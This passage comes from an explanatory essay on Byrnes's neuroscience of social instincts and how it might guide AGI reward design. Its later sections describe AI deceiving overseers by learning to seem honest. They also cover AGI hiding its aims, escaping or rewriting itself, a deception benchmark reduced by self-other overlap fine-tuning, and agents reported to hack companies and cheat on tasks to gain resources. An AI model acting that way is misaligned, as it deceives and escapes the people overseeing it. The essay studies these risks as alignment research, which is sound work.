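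Short-term predictors, the second ingredient, extend the reflex to absent people. Thinking of a friend in another city can trigger it, much as thinking of chocolate can make the mouth water.

The third ingredient combines involuntary attention with a learning rate that changes from moment to moment. Suppose someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the floor. A predictor that learned from whatever was on the person's mind would connect alarm with Taylor Swift. Byrnes thinks the brainstem prevents this by turning the eyes and attention to the spider, which interrupts the daydream before the predictor learns. He also thinks the genes can set a predictor's learning rate to zero in some states of attention. Such a predictor might keep making predictions while a person imagines a scene, but learn only while the person attends to what is in front of them.

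A commenter objected that this isn't selective enough. If a spider lands on an old exercise bike, the person looks at the bike too, but doesn't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes eventually accepted that people do learn a little of this fear. After one fright, the bike, the basement and the lighting each become weak evidence of danger, perhaps too weak to notice. Spiders on five bikes in five places would make the fear obvious, while a series of harmless bikes would erase it. That seems reasonable, but it means attention only narrows down the possible causes, and repetition is needed to identify the right one.

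The important kind of attention for social instincts is interoception, the sense of how one's own body feels. The May 2026 version introduces an "interoceptive concept finder", a short-term predictor that takes learned concepts of feelings as its context and learns only while the person is attending to their own body. It might learn which unlabelled concept goes with a racing heart. Byrnes compares it to a linear probe, a simple model that AI researchers train to find where a neural network represents something. Learning only at these times protects the predictor from bad data, because a person reading about a furious character has the concept of rage active but may be only slightly angry or not angry at all.

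The fourth ingredient is a brief shift of attention away from one's own bodily feelings. When Zoe walks into the room, the social attention reflex directs the observer's attention to her and, for a fraction of a second, away from the observer's body. The concepts of feelings that become active then no longer have to match the observer's body, only the observer's other thoughts, which are now about Zoe. If she looks tense, the concept of tension becomes active and the concept finder responds. A gate that opens only during the reflex passes the result to the Steering Subsystem as a signal about someone else.

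The same withdrawal of attention also prevents the unlearning. The concept finder doesn't learn while attention is away from the body, so it never makes the two corrections in the table, and the forecast for "he is punched" stays at 0.5.

Other predictors can still learn how Zoe affects the observer. If she is a tyrannical boss, a predictor that uses visual input will forecast stress for the observer whenever she approaches, even when she is cheerful. The concept finder instead responds to how she seems to feel. Byrnes thinks the brain has both kinds of predictor for the same bodily reaction.

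In this design, social instincts can respond directly only to feelings. The Steering Subsystem has no innate variable for saxophones, so it can't use the fact that Zoe is looking at one. An instinct about lying or cheating would have to work through the feelings involved. Byrnes thinks this fits everyday experience. Introspection is less help with the withdrawal of attention itself because, he argues, people rarely notice gaps in attention that last a fraction of a second.

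### The compassion/spite circuit

The main instinct that Byrnes builds from these parts is a circuit for both compassion and spite. Its input is how much pleasure or displeasure another person seems to be feeling. A second variable registers whether that person is a friend or an enemy, and a third is the observer's own arousal, the momentary jump in alertness on recognising someone. Byrnes presents the circuit as a diagram, but a simple formula captures the idea:

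response = friend or enemy (+1 or −1) × arousal × apparent pleasure

Say a colleague looks miserable, with an apparent pleasure of −0.6, and the observer's arousal is 0.5. If the colleague is a friend, the observer's response is 1 × 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.3, which is unpleasant and gives the observer a reason to help. If the colleague is an enemy, the response is −1 × 0.5 × (−0.6) = +0.3, which is schadenfreude.

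Arousal represents how much is at stake. Byrnes feels about equally warm towards his neighbour and his boss, but reacts more strongly to his boss's moods. He thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, so the multiplication is a simplification. The friend-or-enemy variable also has degrees, and at the hostile extreme it leads to physical attack.

In Byrnes's account, other circuits mostly set this variable, and he hasn't worked them out. He suggests that an observer comes to see someone as more of a "friend" if good things happen around that person, for example if they provide food when the observer is hungry. The missing detail matters for the cookie example, because if Alice is a friend, the circuit makes her pleasure at a second cookie pleasant to watch. For the circuit to produce indignation instead, her gain would first have to turn her into something of an enemy. In a comment,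 Byrnes suggests that people do shift towards "enemy" when they make one's life worse, though he hasn't "worked through in detail" how this happens.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes thinks the same circuit also makes people want others to admire them. When Zoe makes eye contact with an observer, turns to face them or says "hey", the observer's social attention reflex fires strongly, and Zoe is probably thinking about the observer. The circuit is therefore especially active when Zoe's feelings are likely to be about the observer. If it rewards the observer at those moments, they will learn to want Zoe to be pleased with them in particular, without needing an extra circuit.

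In Byrnes's experience, compassionate people often aren't the ones who crave admiration most, even though he proposes that one circuit produces both motives. He explains this by differences in what triggers the circuit. Someone who barely reacts to a stranger across the room, but does react to eye contact, will get most of the circuit's reward from other people's opinions of them. He guesses that extraverts and thrill-seekers are more like this, though he hasn't checked. Many autistic people may have the reverse pattern, because they find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it.

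Byrnes used to think that people most want admiration from those they admire. He now thinks the strength of this desire depends on how high-stakes the interaction feels. His nine-year-old worked hard to impress his parents, but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four groups:

| | Other person is not thinking about me | Other person is thinking about me |
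| --- | --- | --- |
| Friend | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

These are names for situations in which one circuit fires, and Byrnes doesn't propose a separate circuit for each.

Sympathy Reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant to think about, which gives people a reason to relieve it, but also a reason to look away, to decide that the friend is fine, or to start seeing the friend as unimportant or an enemy. Byrnes finds this avoidance less puzzling than the fact that anyone keeps paying attention. He explains the attention partly by anxiety, which keeps people's minds on the suffering, and partly by the pleasure they get from imagining how compassionate they look to others.

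That enjoyment comes from Approval Reward, the subject of *Social drives 2* (2025). Byrnes uses it to explain why people seek credit, avoid blame, want prestige and follow the norms of those they look up to. He once treated the wish to be admired as a separate drive, but now considers it an effect of Approval Reward. He speculates that a typical person may turn their attention to how others see them 10,000 times a day, getting a little reward each time.

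One reader agreed that this could explain why people follow norms, but said it didn't explain why anyone first punished others for breaking them, since punishing a liar wins approval only if people already take punishment as a sign of valuing honesty. Byrnes replied that the pattern could start with ordinary conflicts, such as a girl getting angry because her sister's vote for sushi threatens pizza night. Once everyone has learned that anger shows what a person cares about, people can win approval by getting angry at the right targets. The reader tentatively found this plausible, but still wanted an explanation of how someone becomes a friend or an enemy.

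### Evidence and confidence

A simpler theory, similar to one a reader proposed, is that genes supply detectors for other people's expressions. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, or at least not the main explanation, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. This is a good argument against a theory based only on faces, but blind people can still hear laughter and crying. In 2019 Byrnes made the stronger claim that deaf-blind people have the usual social emotions, which he qualified with "as far as I know".

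Some of the animal evidence comes from rats that free other rats. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues placed a free rat of the Sprague-Dawley strain in an arena with a rat trapped in a restrainer that opened only from the outside, for an hour a day over 12 days. When the trapped rat was a stranger from another strain, Long-Evans, only 4 of 16 free rats learned to open the door. When it was a Long-Evans cagemate, 5 of 7 did. Of 12 rats that had previously lived with one Long-Evans rat for two weeks, 8 learned to free Long-Evans strangers. Among Sprague-Dawley rats raised from birth with Long-Evans rats, 5 of 8 freed Long-Evans strangers, but only 1 of 8 freed strangers of their own strain.

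The groups were small, and the 2024 review *In search of prosociality in rodents* reports that only four of seven studies found effects of strain or familiarity. But the results fit the idea that experience sets a friend-or-enemy variable, which generalises to similar individuals. They provide no evidence about how a rat registers another's distress, the main subject of Byrnes's theory. He concedes that the rats may not need transient empathetic simulation. Perhaps a happy rat squeaks in a certain way, and other rats find the sound innately rewarding.

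The rats may also have wanted company, since both animals stayed in the arena after the door opened. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen note in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening* (2019) that researchers disagree about this. In their experiment, rats opened the door more often and sooner for a cagemate than for an empty restrainer, which fits either motive. Byrnes couldn't immediately find evidence on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they hate, so there is even less evidence in rodents for the spite half of the circuit.

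Byrnes is less confident about the more specific parts of his theory. He considers the innate detectors and short-term predictors "rock-solid", and feels "pretty good" about the third and fourth ingredients. He calls the particular circuits, including the one for compassion and spite, much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". The fourth ingredient probably deserves more caution than he gives it, because every social instinct in his theory depends on it and he has no direct evidence for the withdrawal of attention.

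Many of the brain locations are guesses too. Byrnes would look for the social attention reflex in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, because many of the small cell groups there are involved in social behaviour. He puts the interoceptive concept finder somewhere in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, then lists three other candidates and says he really doesn't know. He expects "friend" and "enemy" to be two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as the hypothalamus's hunger and fullness neurons do, but as far as he knows nobody has found them.

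Byrnes proposes a way to find the cells behind the social attention reflex, the signal he originally called "thinking of a conspecific". Researchers would first locate one of the innate detectors, such as the face detector, then trace where its outputs go and study each target. To support the theory, the cells would have to respond when the animal has company. They would also have to draw its attention away from its own body and stop the concept finder from learning while they did so.

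## Using the model to design an AI's motivations

Byrnes studies instincts because he expects someone will one day have to write them in code. In his 2019 post, he points out that the genome building a human has the same task as a programmer building an AI. Both have to point a goal system at things in the world, but the learner represents the world in "a complicated, idiosyncratic, learned data structure". In an AI that learns by reinforcement, the goal system is the reward function, which the programmer writes before the AI has learned anything. Code that rewarded fairness would therefore have to refer to a concept of fairness that the AI doesn't have yet.

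### What helps the programmer and what doesn't

Unlike the genome, researchers can record the activity of an artificial network and search for the pattern that goes with a concept. This is part of the field called interpretability. Byrnes supports this work, but in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) he gives four reasons not to rely on it. First, some of what a mind learns may be hard to describe, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming. Second, if each concept takes careful study, studying millions of them will take too long. Third, a brain-like AGI (one that learns and chooses by principles similar to the brain's) would keep changing as it ran, so the findings would go out of date. Fourth, a company that kept pausing its AGI to check on it would lose to a less careful competitor. The second reason seems weaker than the others for this purpose,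 since attaching a drive to honesty requires finding only a few concepts.

Programmers can also supply labels that no sense organ could. In *Two paths forward* (2022), a chapter of his series, Byrnes suggests that an AGI might learn about people from videos in which humans have marked the characters worth admiring. The labeller can also be another model. A commenter on Byrnes's post *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) noted that developers already train language models with rewards from a second language model, which interprets a written set of principles. The second model has a concept of unfairness, which the brainstem lacks, so it can give a signal that was missing in the cookie puzzle.

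But any judge can react only to what it notices. In the same post, Byrnes compares a penalty for lying, which sounds sensible, with a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds terrible. They are the same penalty, because it arrives only when someone catches the lie. Better detectors catch more lies, but not all of them.

Repeated trials help less than they seem to. Evolution had half a billion years to test drives in vertebrates, and when a drive went wrong, some animals died and others survived. Programmers can run trials much faster, but once an AGI is capable enough to hide its aims or escape, they may not get another trial after a failure. Evolution also tested each drive in roughly the same environment the next generation would live in. An AGI would encounter technologies invented after its training, and it might be able to rewrite its own code.

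Programmers also share a difficulty with the genome. The gosling's "mother" predictor stops learning after the critical period, although the neurons that provide its input may keep changing. In 2026 Byrnes described a similar dilemma for an AGI whose gut reactions learn from labels such as "honest" and "dishonest". If the reactions keep updating, the AGI may come to care about whatever earns the label, including the labeller's mistakes. If they stop updating, they may no longer fit once the AGI has new ideas. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable, though he adds that humanity faces the same dilemma about its own future.

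### Two routes to an AGI with acceptable motives

*Two paths forward* describes two research programmes. In the first, "controlled AGI", the developers decide what the AGI should try to do, such as design a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and use the reward function, interpretability and whatever else works to make it want that. In the second, "social-instinct AGI", they work out the innate drives behind human compassion and morality, edit them, and install the edited drives in the AGI. They wouldn't know the AGI's goals in detail, but their confidence would come from understanding the process that produced those goals.

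Byrnes recommends working on both approaches, because each could support the other and nobody knows whether either is feasible. He is more hopeful about social instincts, partly because people who have them sometimes behave well, whereas there is no example in nature of a controlled AGI.

This preference also leads Byrnes to want neuroscientists to study the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex. Understanding the hypothalamus and brainstem would mostly help people decide what motivations a brain-like AGI should have, while understanding the cortex's learning algorithm would bring such an AGI much closer. If researchers work out the learning algorithm first, developers will have a powerful learner without knowing what to write in its reward function. Byrnes thinks research is going in this order, and says that almost nobody in the part of neuroscience that overlaps with AI studies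 the brain's reward function.

Byrnes sees the same neglect in computer science. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change to the reward function can reverse what the system learns. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Swapping the signs would make the same program excellent at losing. In December 2025 Byrnes therefore called for a field of "reward function design", which would look for rewards that make an AGI care about people's welfare, or show that none exist.

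A companion post, *Reward Function Design*, treats human social instincts as an apparent existence proof that some reward functions don't produce ruthless power-seekers. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the human case shows only that such a reward function can work in a human body, after a human childhood, among others of roughly equal power.

### The 2026 proposal

Byrnes spent four months of 2026 trying to turn his theory of social instincts into a plan. He imagines that someone has worked out the cortex's algorithm and asks him what reward function to use. He starts from Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, the two friendly outcomes of the compassion/spite circuit.

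Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous. It makes an agent want others to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, and a very capable agent with only that desire might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this. In people, it leads to pride, respect for other people's preferences and a wish to live by shared norms, and few people with those traits would drug a stranger by force.

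To build the two rewards, the programmer would need three things. The first is a set of concepts for human feelings, labelled so that the reward function can read them. Byrnes leans towards finding these by interpretability. He doubts that programmers could write them in by hand, because a concept of anger is useless without its learned links to faces, voices and situations. The second is a way to make the AGI use these concepts when it notices or thinks about a person. This is easier to program than to encode in a genome, since ordinary machine learning can already supply detectors for things like human speech. The third is the code that turns the resulting signal into reward.

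That still leaves open what the AGI would take pride in. Byrnes illustrates the choice with Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob might do so because people he admires love wine ("person-first"). Or he might enjoy wine first, come to admire others who enjoy it, and end up proud of being like them ("desire-first").

Byrnes distrusts the person-first path for an AGI. If its developers reward it whenever a supervisor named Hugh approves of it, Hugh will show approval every time it is rewarded, even on occasions that don't involve honesty. The AGI is therefore likely to learn to seem honest, which is also easier to learn than actual honesty because how it comes across affects what Hugh does next. On the desire-first path, the programmer would make the AGI find confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful. Byrnes hopes this delight would lead, through Approval Reward, to pride in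 being clear and truthful with others. He thinks this is how he became scrupulous about honesty.

The result would be what Byrnes calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people what it found, whether or not they liked it. He says of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but it is his favourite because everything else he can think of seems worse.

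The weakest step in the plan is the one from enjoying understanding to being honest with others. Many people love working things out and still lie. Byrnes attributes the connection to a kind of cross-talk between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others, but says he is still quite uncertain how that works. He also admits that nobody who knew about algorithms but not about people would design an honest machine this way. He can't decide whether that is a reason for alarm or a sign that there are other useful designs still to be found.

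### Spite, status and strangers

Human social instincts also produce cruelty, vanity and indifference to outsiders, so Byrnes doesn't want to copy them unedited. Spite looks easiest to remove, since the programmer could permanently set the friend-or-enemy variable to "friend". The AGI would then always find a rival's misery unpleasant, but it could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims.

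Even this edit may have a drawback. The AGI is supposed to read other people's feelings through its own, so one that has never felt spite may be bad at recognising it. Byrnes suggests keeping such emotions at a very low level, keeping them only during training, or finding some non-biological substitute.

Status-seeking is harder to remove, because in Byrnes's theory it comes from Approval Reward. Turning that reward down would also weaken the AGI's pride and restraint, which are supposed to keep Sympathy Reward in check. The desire-first path is meant to change what the AGI seeks approval for, but it may not be enough.

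The drives could also attach to the wrong things. An AGI might be as indifferent to humans as humans are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Innate detectors for faces and voices settle only the clear cases, and people differ about flies and bees. The wish to avoid sharing someone's pain can also change whom a person cares about. Byrnes would tune the detectors to humans specifically and rely on human wishes to protect animals. Animals' welfare would then depend on how much people care about it, and he concedes that people mostly want animals treated well when this requires no sacrifice from them.

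### Upbringing and power

Some people suggest raising an AGI in a loving human family. Byrnes replies that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and often someone lost a limb. A loving home makes a child kind because the child has drives that respond to it, and a programmer would have to build those drives into the AGI first. Jilk and colleagues proposed in 2017 to build such drives and then raise the AGI in a family, which Byrnes considers reasonable but perhaps impractical. An AGI that ran 1,000 times faster than a brain could live through 20 years in about a week, but 5,000 hours of conversation with a human would take seven months even if nobody slept. Running many copies in parallel would help, and learning from sped-up videos might too.

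He also doubts that the effects of a good childhood would last. An AGI that keeps learning will tend to settle into whatever suits its innate drives in the world it lives in, as children do after they leave home. But it might take irreversible actions early, or rewrite itself to make its first desires permanent, and in either case its upbringing would matter a great deal.

An AGI's power is a more serious problem, because much human decency may depend on the chance of getting caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to be dishonest, he pictures being found out and feeling ashamed. A sufficiently capable AGI could make plans in which discovery was inconceivable. He counters that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, even though they don't expect either to walk in on them. He himself dreads being caught in lies that nobody would mind, but is happy to annoy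 people by disagreeing when he is sure he's right, which suggests that pride motivates him more than fear.

Byrnes concludes that such pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in some designs. Evidence from humans can't establish which ones. His example of a ruler who stayed sane and humble is Lee Kuan Yew, who had plenty of power for 30 years but still depended on other people, which an AGI might not.

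For this reason, *Two paths forward* warns against arguing that an AGI with human drives will behave like a human. The argument would work only if the AGI were within the human range in every respect, and it won't be. Developers would need to understand how each drive combines with experience, and Byrnes says the textbook on that subject is "yet-to-be-written". Even then, competition could undo their work by favouring selfish AGIs over generous ones.

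### How much of this applies to language models

Today's language models get much of their behaviour without any social reward. Developers first train them to predict human text, which also enables them to write it. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and thinks nothing in biology resembles it. A child who overhears people comforting each other won't necessarily do the same unless something makes it rewarding, whereas a language model trained on those conversations can write consoling replies straight away. At this stage, developers therefore hardly face the genome's problem of attaching innate drives to learned concepts.

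The puzzle about lying and getting caught returns when developers add reinforcement learning. The commenter who described the second model as a judge argued that prediction gives a language model a range of possible behaviours, and reinforcement learning then selects among them. The puzzle applies fully to that selection, so reward function design is relevant to current models even if the compassion/spite circuit isn't.

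In 2025 Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio reported an attempt to give language models something resembling empathy, using a method called "self-other overlap" fine-tuning. They took pairs of similar prompts, one about the model and one about somebody else, and trained the model to process the two more alike. In their test, a burglar asks the model which room to go to, and the answer counts as deceptive if the model sends him to the room with the cheap item instead of the valuable one. Deceptive answers fell from about 74 to 17 per cent in Mistral 7B, from 100 to 9 per cent in Gemma 2 27B, and from 100 to 3 per cent in a model with 78 billion parameters.

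These effects are large, but it isn't clear that they have much to do with empathy. A model that confuses itself with the burglar might name the room it would choose for itself, without caring about him or about honesty. (Many honest people would lie to a burglar.) Byrnes's argument about tofu and feta also implies that further training should wear away the overlap unless something protects it.

Byrnes doesn't expect language models to be the main danger. In *My AGI safety research*, posted on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) repeats his view that human intelligence comes from a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which is "different from and more powerful than LLMs". He says that nobody knows how this algorithm works, but that someone will eventually copy or reinvent it. In January he argued that imitation makes language models easier to align but also limits them, so they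 can't really work things out beyond what humans already know. For example, he said they failed "wildly, comically" at founding a company and building it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help.

Some of that now looks too strong. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents became able to automate hours-long software tasks in 2025. The following summer, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet, hacked other companies, and coordinated in swarms to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. The three campaign against superintelligence and tell the story dramatically, but no human kept those agents on track. These events don't show that a language model could run a company for years, which is harder.

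Byrnes's argument about efficiency is stronger. Babies still learn language much faster than language models do, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*. Byrnes often compares a person, who can learn to drive in about a week, with self-driving cars, which took dozens of experts 15 years and $5 billion to develop. Readers objected that the learner driver has had years of everyday experience, and that engineers have spent a century adapting cars and roads to people. This explains part of the gap, but it doesn't show that the cars' learning algorithms are as good as the brain's.

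*My research agenda and work*, an alignment researcher's account of a plan that builds on language models, makes a different forecast. It argues that developers will probably add continuous learning and better self-direction to these models, and that the result is the kind of AI most likely to become capable of taking control. It accepts that Byrnes's scenario could overtake this one. If the forecast is right, Byrnes's questions about changing concepts and frozen reactions will apply to language models too, because those questions concern any system that keeps learning after its developers have shaped its motives.

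### Reception among neuroscientists

Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay, is sympathetic to Byrnes's theory even though he co-wrote the 2014 paper that questioned whether the cortex is uniform. A researcher can evidently have that doubt and still find the division between learning and steering useful.

In the January 2026 revision, Byrnes expects many computational neuroscientists in the "connectionist" tradition to agree that the cortex learns from scratch, and cites Randall O'Reilly, who has said so explicitly. The closest match he has found to his own view is George Ellis and Mark Solms's 2017 book *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*, which divides the brain into "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" domains along similar lines but got little attention. He counts most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, and cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum among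 those who disagree with him.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain has a reward function. Byrnes thinks much of this dispute is about definitions. The brain doesn't run any of the algorithms that computer scientists currently call reinforcement learning, but it does do reinforcement learning in the older psychological sense, in which animals repeat what has worked out well for them. He says his own hypotheses about social instincts most need experimental data, especially maps of the connections between neurons.
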